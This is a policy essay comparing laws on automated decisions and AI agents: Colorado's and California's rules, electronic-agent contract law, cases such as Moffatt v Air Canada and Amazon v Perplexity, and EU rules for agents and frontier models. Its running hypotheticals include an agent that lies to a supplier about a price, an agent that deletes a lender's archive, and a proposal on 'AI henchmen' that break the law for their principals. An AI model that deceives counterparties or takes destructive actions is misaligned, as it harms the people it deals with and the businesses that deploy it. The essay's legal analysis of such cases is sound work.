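The act's exclusions depend partly on technique, which raises the same trouble that the EU had. The act exempts a list of familiar products, including calculators, databases, firewalls and spell-checkers, but it exempts spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and use no machine learning, foundation models (large general-purpose models) or large language models. Suppose both benefits offices moved to Colorado and had a caseworker study each flagged claim. The second city's spreadsheet, with points that caseworkers chose, would be exempt. The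 first city's spreadsheet has the same points, but they came from a regression on old claims, so it is unclear whether it uses machine learning. The city's lawyers would say that the learning happened once, in another program. If payments stopped automatically, though, neither spreadsheet would require human analysis, and the act would cover both whether or not the first used machine learning.

Another exemption covers tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft material for human review. This is sensible for a program that puts dates in order, but riskier for a language model that condenses a ten-page application into five lines and leaves out the applicant's best job. That omission may determine whether the applicant gets an interview, even though the model gave no score.

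Chatbots that give consumers information are exempt if nobody marketed, configured or intended them for use in a consequential decision and their acceptable use policies forbid such use. A developer can meet most of these requirements with paperwork. But the act refers to what "a person" intended, not only the developer, so an employer who pastes job applications into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten probably can't rely on the exemption. The developer probably has no duties in that case, because its duties apply only if it offered the product for such decisions.

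PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) described the new act as shifting focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That description fits most of the act, but not the spreadsheet clause.

The act mainly requires deployers to give people information. A deployer must give notice before using the software, but a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is bad for the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving the firm 60 days to fix the problem, and the act creates no new right to sue. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act in the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths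 of one employee's time.

### Who has to prove that the human mattered

The act left the attorney general to clarify what "materially influence" means. Draft rules published in August 2026 offered the public two competing tests, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warned that the choice between them would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. After a revised draft in October and a hearing, the attorney general adopted rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December.

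*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text of the rules. A score, rank or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager studies work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, whereas a manager who simply hires the top name on the list can't.

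The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, had objected to the presumption in October, when the draft also required the output to be consistent with the final decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the Chamber that this treats correlation as causation, because a careful reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. The point is sound, because if a reviewer and a program each judge 80% of candidates correctly, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) without either influencing the other.

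A reviewer's agreement with the software should not be treated as proof that the review was superficial, but the employer can still be required to produce evidence of the review. A rejected applicant has no way to find out whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the file or ten seconds. Another weakness of the adopted rules is that they list a decision that departs from the software's output as evidence of real review, which gives a firm a reason to overrule the software occasionally for the record.

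The Chamber also asked the state to exempt software that applies fixed "if-then" cut-offs, arguing that such tools "exercise no discretion of their own". This is close to asking for the intentional stance back, since people would predict a program with discretion by its aims rather than its instructions. Lack of discretion is a poor reason for an exemption here. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who loses a home-buying grant because software finds their income above a $75,000 limit. The software has no discretion, but it might have the wrong income, and a notice that names the limit lets the applicant spot the mistake. By October the draft accepted a consistently applied hard cut-off as a ground for rebutting the presumption, so the Chamber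 had already won part of what it wanted.

Under another provision of the August draft, a deployer breaks the law if it can't explain how the software influenced a decision or give the main reasons accurately. The lender could meet that duty for its points table in an afternoon, but meeting it for a large neural network might be very hard. This matters for the choice of trigger, because a rule that names no technique can still be hardest to meet for the techniques that cause the problem.

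Three consumer groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, told the state that deployers could use several provisions in the drafts to evade responsibility. The groups did get a broader definition of financial services. The August definition listed loans, accounts and payment plans, while the adopted one also names loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

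Firms will have duties under the new act from 1 January, but the state may not be able to enforce them yet. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop the 2024 act, the US Justice Department filed its own complaint, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. Later accounts suggest that the case survived the new act, although *Colorado Workplace Compliance News Resources*, from the compliance vendor KPA, took the view that the act had overtaken it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended, and Staney wrote on 3 December that the hold lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

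### California's higher bar

California's rules on ADMT, made under its privacy act, start to apply to businesses on the same day. They cover software only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business is outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the state's privacy agency removed that in 2025 after businesses objected.

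California also exempts spreadsheets, but only if they don't replace human decision-making. This clause is better than Colorado's because an official can apply it without knowing where the spreadsheet's numbers came from.

California's rules also leave out many smaller organisations. They apply only to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado's act has no such thresholds and also applies to charities. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and internet companies, complained that Colorado's "non-de minimis" standard was far lower than California's and could cover general-purpose tools even where a human kept full authority.

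California's civil rights regulator uses a broader definition in its employment rules, which took effect in October 2025. They define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes a decision about a job or "facilitates human decision making", as Seyfarth explains. A wide definition does little harm here because the rules mostly confirm that existing bans on discrimination apply to software. The privacy rules create new duties, so the state has more reason to limit what they cover.

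Ordered from the largest part that software must play to the smallest, the tests look roughly like this:

| Law | The software's part in the decision | Does technique affect coverage? |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 (officials and firms) | Sole basis | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Sole basis, including a score that another firm draws strongly on | No |
| UK, 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | No |
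| California, privacy rules | Replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | No |
| Colorado, 2026 | Materially influences it | Yes, for spreadsheets |
| Canada, federal directive | Assists or replaces human judgement | No |
| California, employment rules | Makes or facilitates it | No |

### One résumé-ranking tool under three laws

An employer has 87 applicants for a job and ten interview slots (the numbers come from an example in Colorado's August draft). Software scores each résumé and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter then chooses whom to invite. The employer is assumed to be large enough for California's rules, and each law is assumed to apply where the applicants live.

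| What the recruiter does | GDPR | California privacy rules | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites the top ten without opening a file | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Reads the top 30 and picks ten: the 57 nobody read | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Reads the top 30 and picks ten: the 20 read and rejected | Probably not | Not covered | Presumed covered |
| Reads all 87, with the scores in view | Probably not | Not covered | Presumed covered |
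| Reads all 87 and never opens the ranking | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The employer could truthfully say that a trained recruiter reviewed the shortlist and made the final choice. But the ranking alone decided the outcome for the 57 people below the shortlist cutoff. A firm that asks whether a human was involved in "the process" as a whole will get the wrong answer for two-thirds of its applicants, so the test has to be applied to each applicant separately.

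In the fourth row, the result depends on how the recruiter worked. Half an hour for 87 files is about 21 seconds each. In Colorado, the employer would find it hard to show that the recruiter spent the time "reasonably necessary" for a real review, and such a quick review might also bring the decision under the GDPR and California's rules. All three laws would then apply, differing only in who has to provide the evidence. In California, the employer judges for itself whether its recruiter was involved enough, and if it decides the answer is yes, applicants get no notice that could lead them to question that judgment. Colorado's presumption avoids this problem but makes careful employers keep records.

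The laws also impose different requirements on the decisions they cover. The GDPR prohibits the decision in the first row unless an exception applies. California requires employers to give notice before using the tool, but they don't have to offer an opt-out if the tool only assesses ability to do the job and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. In Colorado, a rejected applicant gets an explanation within 30 days. If they ask for a human review, the employer must finish it within 45 days, and under the adopted rules AI "may not assist". New York City has a narrower law on hiring software, and employers have found it easy to stay outside its scope.

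The rules on automated decisions could also apply to a supplier. If a separate company scored the résumés and the employer almost always followed its scores, the reasoning in SCHUFA might make the supplier's score a decision under the GDPR, at least if the supplier ran the scoring for its own purposes and not just on the employer's instructions.

### A broad definition that would have removed law

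In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". It defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a simplified output, such as a score, to materially influence or replace human decision-making.

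Unlike a broad definition in a law that protects people, the one in this clause would have reduced protection, because states could no longer have regulated any program that met it. "Data analytics" alone describes much of what insurers, landlords and lenders do with computers. The clause would have put Colorado's existing rules on insurers' algorithms and New York City's hiring law at risk, although neither has much to do with the chatbots that most people had in mind when they heard about a pause on AI rules.

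The clause had exceptions, chiefly for general laws that treat software like anything else, so bans on discrimination would have survived. Oddly, a state could have gone on regulating a points table that credit managers wrote from experience, because it isn't derived from data analytics, but not the trained model that replaced it.

The Senate removed the clause in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The xAI case matters because an executive order can't repeal a state statute. In late November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected both states' rules to start on 1 January, so federal pre-emption still threatens them but hasn't happened.

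Changing the trigger hasn't reduced that threat to Colorado's law. The 2026 act covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, which is almost the same wording as the House clause. If Congress revived that clause, it would cover the new act at least as clearly as the old one.

### Does this reach ordinary office software?

Critics of this approach usually complain that nearly all office software processes personal data and helps somebody decide something. Littler's point about older technologies is fair, and Colorado's lack of a size threshold strengthens it. A charity with six staff may owe an explanation to each applicant its web form rejects for not having a driving licence, even though its director probably doesn't think of the form as automated decision-making technology.

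Supporters can reply that meeting the definition of the technology is only the first of several conditions for the law to apply. A payroll program or a calendar might meet the definition of ADMT, but the law wouldn't cover it because it doesn't materially influence a decision about a job, a home or a loan. Simple software that the law does cover can still do harm. If the web form misreads "licence: full" as "no licence", a short explanation would reveal the error.

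This seems mostly right, but the drafters don't appear to have trusted the test of material influence. If it worked as well as the reply suggests, Colorado would not have needed to exempt spell-checkers and firewalls. Firms could also design their systems to fit the exemptions. A lender could stay outside the act by keeping its points table in a spreadsheet for a loan officer to consult. If it built the same table into its loan software, with the same officer reading the result, the act would presumably apply.

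The reply also depends on the duties being light. Explaining a refusal takes little work whatever the technique, but requiring an annual audit or an impact assessment for every web form would be hard to justify. Canada deals with this by imposing heavier duties where the likely harm is greater. Colorado's act offers another solution by requiring developers to describe, as far as they know, the categories of data they used to train the software. The supplier of a rule-based program has no training data to describe, so the technique affects what the supplier must do but not whether the act applies.

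Under-inclusion is harder to fix. None of the laws in the table would cover the bakery's flour-buying agent, just as none would cover the agent that wipes the lender's archive. The flour-buying agent lied to a mill about a price, but it made no decision about a person. Lawmakers who worry about such cases need a different trigger, whether or not they also regulate automated decisions.

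## Laws, guidance and court rulings on software agents

None of the laws on automated decisions would cover the bakery's flour-buying agent, but contract law has had rules for software like it since the 1990s. Lawyers worried at the time that a sale between two computers might not be a contract, because no person had read or agreed to it.

### Electronic agents and automated systems

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, removed that doubt in the United States. It is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some version. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automatic tool that starts an action or answers electronic messages on its own, without a person reviewing what it does. The drafters' examples were an online bookshop that confirms orders by machine and a carmaker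 whose computer orders parts under preset conditions. The definition does not refer to goals, beliefs or intelligence, so it covers both the flour-buying agent and a ten-line script.

The drafters described an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own" and held its user responsible for the results. They also thought AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. The act therefore uses the word "agent" for something that isn't a legal agent. An employer can sometimes refuse a deal because a human buyer exceeded their authority, but that ground doesn't apply to a tool, which has no legal authority to act for anyone.

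The act mainly makes contracts valid, but one provision protects people who deal with a program. If someone accidentally orders 100 books instead of 10, a human clerk might question the order. If the bookshop's software gives them no chance to correct the error, they can cancel, provided they report it promptly and don't keep the benefit.

A 2005 United Nations convention covers much the same software but calls it an "automated message system". The working group that prepared the convention had objected that comparing such a system to a sales agent was misleading, because some rules of agency law, such as those limiting a principal's liability for an agent's faults, didn't fit a machine. Tasmania's *Electronic Transactions Act 2000* uses the UN term but defines it in almost the same words as the American act.

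The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to imply that software has an independent will. They also left out "artificial intelligence" because they wanted one term to cover both rule-based software and AI. UNCITRAL does note, however, that AI systems carry out actions to achieve set objectives, and not simply a set list of actions. This is close to the difference between predicting from the intentional stance and predicting from the design stance. UNCITRAL accepted the difference but saw no reason to make the law depend on it.

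The model law defines an automated system as one that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The word "necessary" is included so that a system doesn't fall outside the law merely because somebody oversees it. For example, a lender could not avoid the law by hiring a clerk to click "approve" if the software could run without the clerk.

Unless the parties agree otherwise, the model law attributes a system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. An optional article prevents the other party from relying on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. In Sartor's example of the gold ring on sale for €20, the buyer could see from the photograph that something was wrong. But the seller might still lose, because the mistake was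 in the seller's own database and a court might think the seller should have expected it to cause bad offers.

A 2023 draft included principles on state of mind, but the final text has no article on the subject, so each country must decide what a program's user "knew". *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft written in collaboration with UNCITRAL, still refers to automated systems rather than agents.

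### Four disputes about software that acted

In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's courts had to decide what a program's user knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and in April 2017 an oversight cut it off from outside prices. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program lacked market data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

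Quoine argued that the buyers had made an obvious mistake and that B2C2 must have known. The trial judge compared the trading programs to a kitchen blender that saves a cook from mixing by hand, and considered what the programmer knew. In 2020 most of the Court of Appeal agreed with this approach. They asked what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, and whether he had meant to exploit other people's mistakes. They found that he had not, so Quoine was in breach of contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

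The majority's approach depends on the programs being deterministic, that is, always producing the same output from the same input. The programmer had effectively chosen the price in advance. But nobody at the bakery or the model's developer had thought about the flour-buying agent inventing a rival offer, so examining a programmer's state of mind would not help. Mance's question would still be useful, and it resembles UNCITRAL's optional article.

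In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal called that a remarkable submission. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$800, including interest and fees. The tribunal didn't need to decide what the chatbot believed or intended. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites it as authority for holding firms responsible for what their automated agents do.

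In *Mobley v Workday*, the word "agent" had its older legal meaning and referred to a company, not its software. Derek Mobley claims that software from Workday, which supplies recruitment systems to employers, helped to reject him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed Mobley to argue that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday and so made the company their legal agent. She did not decide whether his claim was true.

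Lin did distinguish between kinds of software, noting that, according to the complaint, Workday's tools took part in the decision rather than applying the employers' criteria in a "rote way". A vendor whose program only applied an employer's fixed cut-off might therefore avoid liability, but the employer chose the cut-off and could still be liable for it. A more serious gap would arise if a vendor avoided liability when its own points table rejected people unfairly. It would be odd to excuse that vendor merely because the table was simple.

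Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon argued that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and that its access broke computer-fraud laws. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and needs only the customer's permission. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon in a preliminary order, reasoning that a customer's permission is not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

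Perplexity's argument borrows from agency law, since a customer could ask a friend to place an order. But a court can decide the case without a general test of whether software is an agent. It can ask whether Amazon may exclude a program that a customer has chosen, and the answer could apply equally to a script that logs in every morning to check prices.

### Excuses, personhood and products

A California statute, AB 316, has ruled out one version of Air Canada's argument since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, so in the flour case the mill would still have to prove fraud or carelessness. AB 316 applies only to AI, but this limit hardly matters, because judges are unlikely to accept that a points table acted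 autonomously.

Other states have concentrated on legal personhood. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny it to AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Tennessee law of April 2026 excludes AI, algorithms, other software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person", according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Its sponsors cited, among other reasons, companies that had appointed robots as chief executives (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

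Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes its sponsor, Cody Maynard, as saying that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. A Washington legislator proposed a bill in response to a vote in the city of Everett that gave a river legal rights. That bill lists AI as a non-person, along with weather and atmospheric gases.

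The Regulatory Review criticises the bills for treating an unsettled science as certain and suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. That objection is strongest against proposals like Ohio's, which would declare that no AI system is conscious. But personhood and consciousness are separate questions, since companies are legal persons and nobody thinks they are conscious.

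The bans change little about liability. Software wasn't a legal person before them, and they don't determine whether the bakery or the model's developer should pay the mill. They would probably also allow Sartor's proposal, since it gives the program no rights.

New Jersey bill A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products and make their providers liable for injuries to users, even if the providers had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Businesses that make a chatbot available could be liable as well as its developer. One committee approved the bill in October 2026, and it was in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November.

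EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, written with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay under the slogan "products, not people", would make providers liable for injuries they cause through a chatbot, without proof of fault. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill from February, has the same rule. The technology trade group NetChoice opposes the Illinois bill because it removes the need to show fault and doesn't clearly define when a provider has caused an injury through a chatbot. The second objection is stronger. Product liability law has long allowed claims without proof of carelessness, but it usually requires a defect, and it isn't obvious what counts as a defect in a sentence.

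Calling a chatbot a product means judging it by what a user could expect it to do safely, which is closer to the design stance than to the intentional stance. If a financial loss counted as an injury, a person with Moffatt's complaint wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The New Jersey bill might not help the mill, because the bill protects users of chatbots and the mill was bargaining with somebody else's purchasing software.

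### Agents under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act and the draft technical standards that support it have no category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that lawmakers intended this, because a general definition of AI systems wouldn't need rewriting whenever engineers found a new way to build one. An AI agent meets every part of the definition. The duties that apply depend on the agent's field of work, its external actions and the people it affects.

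A recruitment agent that ranks CVs and drafts rejections is high-risk under the Act. An accounting agent that checks invoices and triggers payments usually isn't, but it becomes high-risk if it starts to assess people's creditworthiness. The two agents might run on the same model and call tools in the same way. The paper therefore advises providers to start by listing everything the agent can do, the data and systems it can reach, and the people it affects, rather than by debating its architecture.

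The Act classifies a system by the part of life it affects before considering how much damage it can do there, which suits most of the lender's software. The agent that sends loan refusals is high-risk because it helps to decide who gets credit, and it would be high-risk even if it sent no emails. File tidying is not on the list of high-risk uses, even though a mistake by the file-tidying agent could destroy the archive.

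The existing rules may be stricter for high-risk agents than the drafters expected. An agent's behaviour may change as it stores information and reacts to results, and the change may eventually amount to a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that providers can't currently meet the Act's requirements for a high-risk agent if they can't trace how its behaviour drifts. It also recommends using controls outside the model to limit an agent's access, so that security doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

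Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, agree that most agents are AI systems and that many aren't high-risk, but are less satisfied with the result. They argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. An agent can acquire new tools after the sale, and its behaviour may depend on one company's model, another's surrounding program and access granted by a third. They also doubt that the Act's measures of accuracy and consistency show whether an agent can do a long task reliably. In one example, an AI agent running an office vending machine lost money partly because staff talked it into discounts.

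These criticisms concern the Act's duties and their enforcement more than what the Act covers. Adding the word "agent" to the definition of an AI system would change nothing, because the definition already covers agents. The word could be useful at a later step, to identify AI systems that act without approval and should have extra duties such as continuous monitoring. The EU would still need to define "agent", but a mistake in that definition would put a product under the wrong set of duties instead of removing it from the law.

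### Eleven attempts to describe agentic AI

Official guidance already contains many candidate definitions. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven frameworks and concluded that they repeat four errors.

| Alleged error | Example | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Giving software human faculties | New South Wales guidance, in which agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide" | A language model predicts likely text |
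| Requiring several agents | The EU's data protection supervisor, which keeps "agentic AI" for software that coordinates other agents | One model with access to tools is enough |
| Treating autonomy as a matter of degree | The EU AI Act's "varying levels of autonomy" | A program becomes agentic when a loop carries out the model's output and returns the result to it |
| Mistaking stored text for learning | A Bank of Singapore press release about "memory and learning" | The model stays fixed, and other software adds old text to its input |

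The second criticism is the most convincing. A single model that can write to a customer database may do as much damage as a team of ten. A law that applied only to systems with several agents would encourage firms to combine them into one, with no benefit to anybody.

The first criticism is harder to accept, because Osmond and Jego use the same kinds of words they object to. They define an agentic system as one that "pursues defined goals" by "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". Their difficulty in avoiding such language is some evidence for Dennett's view that it is often the only practical way to predict a complex system. The model in the flour-buying agent does predict likely text, but knowing that doesn't help anyone guess what the agent will do when the mill refuses a discount.

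Osmond and Jego have a better argument about where rules should apply. An agent can act only through the tools, accounts and permissions someone has given it, and an inspector can read those. Osmond and Jego infer that an agent can't put data to new uses unless a developer failed to restrict its access. Yet when they criticise the EU's AI Act, they describe an agent's intermediate steps as "inherently unforeseeable" to the original developer. Both statements can be true, because permissions limit what an agent can do, but people still need some way to predict what it will do within those limits.

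They are right that running a model in a loop is a change of design. But a firm can require approval for every action, for payments over €500 or for none, so agents that run in a loop still vary in autonomy. Their point about learning is correct for most current products, whose models don't change during use. It matters less to a regulator than they suggest, because an agent that behaves differently after collecting three months of notes may need another test even if its model is the same.

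The eleven frameworks also provide less evidence than they might appear to. Only the AI Act is binding law. One of the others is an academic paper, another is the bank's press release, and several don't try to define agents. Osmond and Jego blame the errors on a lack of engineers among the drafters, but they offer no records of who wrote the texts. One of the bodies they criticise is the US government's technical standards institute.

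Their emphasis on permissions suggests a usable trigger. A law could cover software that can send messages, move money or change records outside itself without a person's approval. An inspector could check this from the software's access settings, without applying a mathematical test for goals. The trigger would include scripted programs, which seems right if the concern is unapproved payments or deleted files. It would also include much harmless software, such as a program that emails birthday greetings, so the duties must depend on what the permissions allow.

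### American bank guidance leaves agents out

US bank regulators' guidance on managing the risks of models currently exempts agentic AI. The three main federal regulators replaced their earlier guidance in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

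| Software at the lender | Does the guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| Points table that credit managers wrote from experience | Probably not |
| Trained model that scores applicants | Yes |
| AI agent that gathers records and sends the refusal | No, though a separate scoring model inside it may still count |

The regulators' guidance therefore covers statistical models but excludes both the simplest software and the most novel. Leaving out the simplest software is reasonable in guidance about errors in statistical estimates, because a table written from experience contains no estimate to validate. Leaving out the most novel is harder to defend, since novelty is usually a reason for more care. The regulators may have thought that advice written for statistical models would mislead banks that applied it to agents. They plan to ask banks how they use AI, including agents, before deciding what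 to do next.

The guidance has little practical effect because it isn't enforceable and regulators won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They also expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But the bulletin doesn't define "agentic", so if a binding rule later copied its scope, a bank could gain an exemption by putting its scoring model inside a chatbot and calling the result agentic.

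### Duties designed for agents

There is still a case for some duties aimed specifically at agents, the simplest of which is identification. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) cites California's 2018 bot law as an early requirement for automated agents to identify themselves. The law is fairly narrow. It forbids only the use of bots to mislead people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote, and it defines a bot simply as an online account whose activity doesn't substantially come from a person.

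The dispute over Comet shows why a business might want shopping agents to identify themselves. A shop can then apply different security checks or contact the company that runs the agent. But it can also turn the agent away to protect its advertising or its own shopping assistant. A duty to identify agents might therefore need to come with a rule on when a large platform may refuse them.

Registration would connect an agent to someone who can pay damages. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has proposed that agents should have to register before taking part in the economy, much as companies register and give an address for legal papers. Blycha and colleagues propose a detailed version in which a register ties each AI system to at least one identified person or company. Software would check the agent's actions against legal instructions before they took effect, and cancelling the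 agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". Blycha and colleagues note that current technical protocols can confirm that an agent has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

An honest bakery would register, but the mill most needs help when nobody admits to running the agent used to cheat it. A register can still help then if businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents, as a car park might refuse cars without number plates. That depends on most businesses joining. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and say it still needs practical testing. There is also no obvious reason to limit the register to AI, because a mill that receives a false offer needs to know who sent it, even if the sender used a script.

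Law-following design relies more heavily on the intentional stance. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, warns of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and will break the law for them when the principals would benefit. It proposes that the law impose duties directly on agents, without making them legal persons or giving them rights, and that developers build agents that refuse illegal orders. Its warning applies especially to agents that work for governments, where officials who refuse unlawful orders have been an important safeguard. A scripted program doesn't interpret its orders, so it can't refuse them in this sense, and the duty makes sense only for fairly capable agents.

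Osmond and Jego criticise a related proposal by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, under which an agent would consider whether a planned action would break a particular treaty before taking it. They object that a model's written reasoning is a statistical output and can't replace hard limits on access. That is a good reason not to rely on the reasoning alone, but access limits aren't enough either. The flour-buying agent needs permission to send emails, and a permission system can't easily detect a false price in them. A well-designed product would probably combine access limits with an agent trained not to lie.

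### What counts as one agent

A register needs an entry for each agent, and the number of agents depends on what counts as one. An agent could be the trained model, a running copy of it, or the deployment, which is the complete product as one company has set it up, including its instructions and permissions.

Suppose a law requires registration of any agent that handles more than 1,000 loan files a day. A lender handles 2,000 a day, split equally among 40 running copies of one AI agent, and 300 similar lenders use the same model.

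| What counts as one agent | Files per agent each day | Must anyone register? |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | 50 | No |
| Deployment | 2,000 | Yes, each lender |
| Model | 600,000 | Yes, the developer |

Blycha and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include a copy that an agent makes of itself and a system of several agents acting together. Under that definition, three agents working as a team could count as four. This may be harmless in a description of the technology, but it would cause trouble in a law that set a fee, an insurance requirement or a limit on damages for each agent.

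In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein separate two tasks. The first is to connect each action to a responsible human or company. The second is to identify an AI that keeps the same goals over time, so that the law can influence its behaviour. For the second task, they propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and pay damages. The AI systems running it would have a reason to control who used its money, so they might sort themselves into stable units that a court could identify.

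That proposal makes most sense for future agents that respond to their own financial incentives. For the lender and the bakery, a court mainly needs the first task done, and existing companies can already own the software and pay. The proposal would also be awkward to introduce in states that have just denied legal personhood to AI, although the legal person would be the company, not the software.

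The best unit probably depends on the duty. Regulators need to deal with the model if a training flaw makes every lender's agent invent documents, whereas somebody has to stop the individual copy if only that copy is deleting the archive. For registration and most liability, the deployment seems the most practical unit, because a particular company chose its permissions and can usually produce its records. That company could still split its product into two deployments of 1,000 files each to stay below the threshold. The obvious remedy is to add up all the files the company handles, which means the law no longer has to count agents.

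## Safety laws for the most capable models

The EU and three American states have put safety duties on companies that train very large AI models. Whether these laws apply depends mainly on the model's training compute and, under the state laws, also on the developer's yearly revenue. An inspector can therefore apply them without deciding whether a model is an agent or what people will use it for.

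### Thresholds in Europe and three states

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech or play chess is outside these rules. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

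The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission counts loss of control over the model among these risks. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it can't avoid the rules by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of complying rather than as proof that there was no risk.

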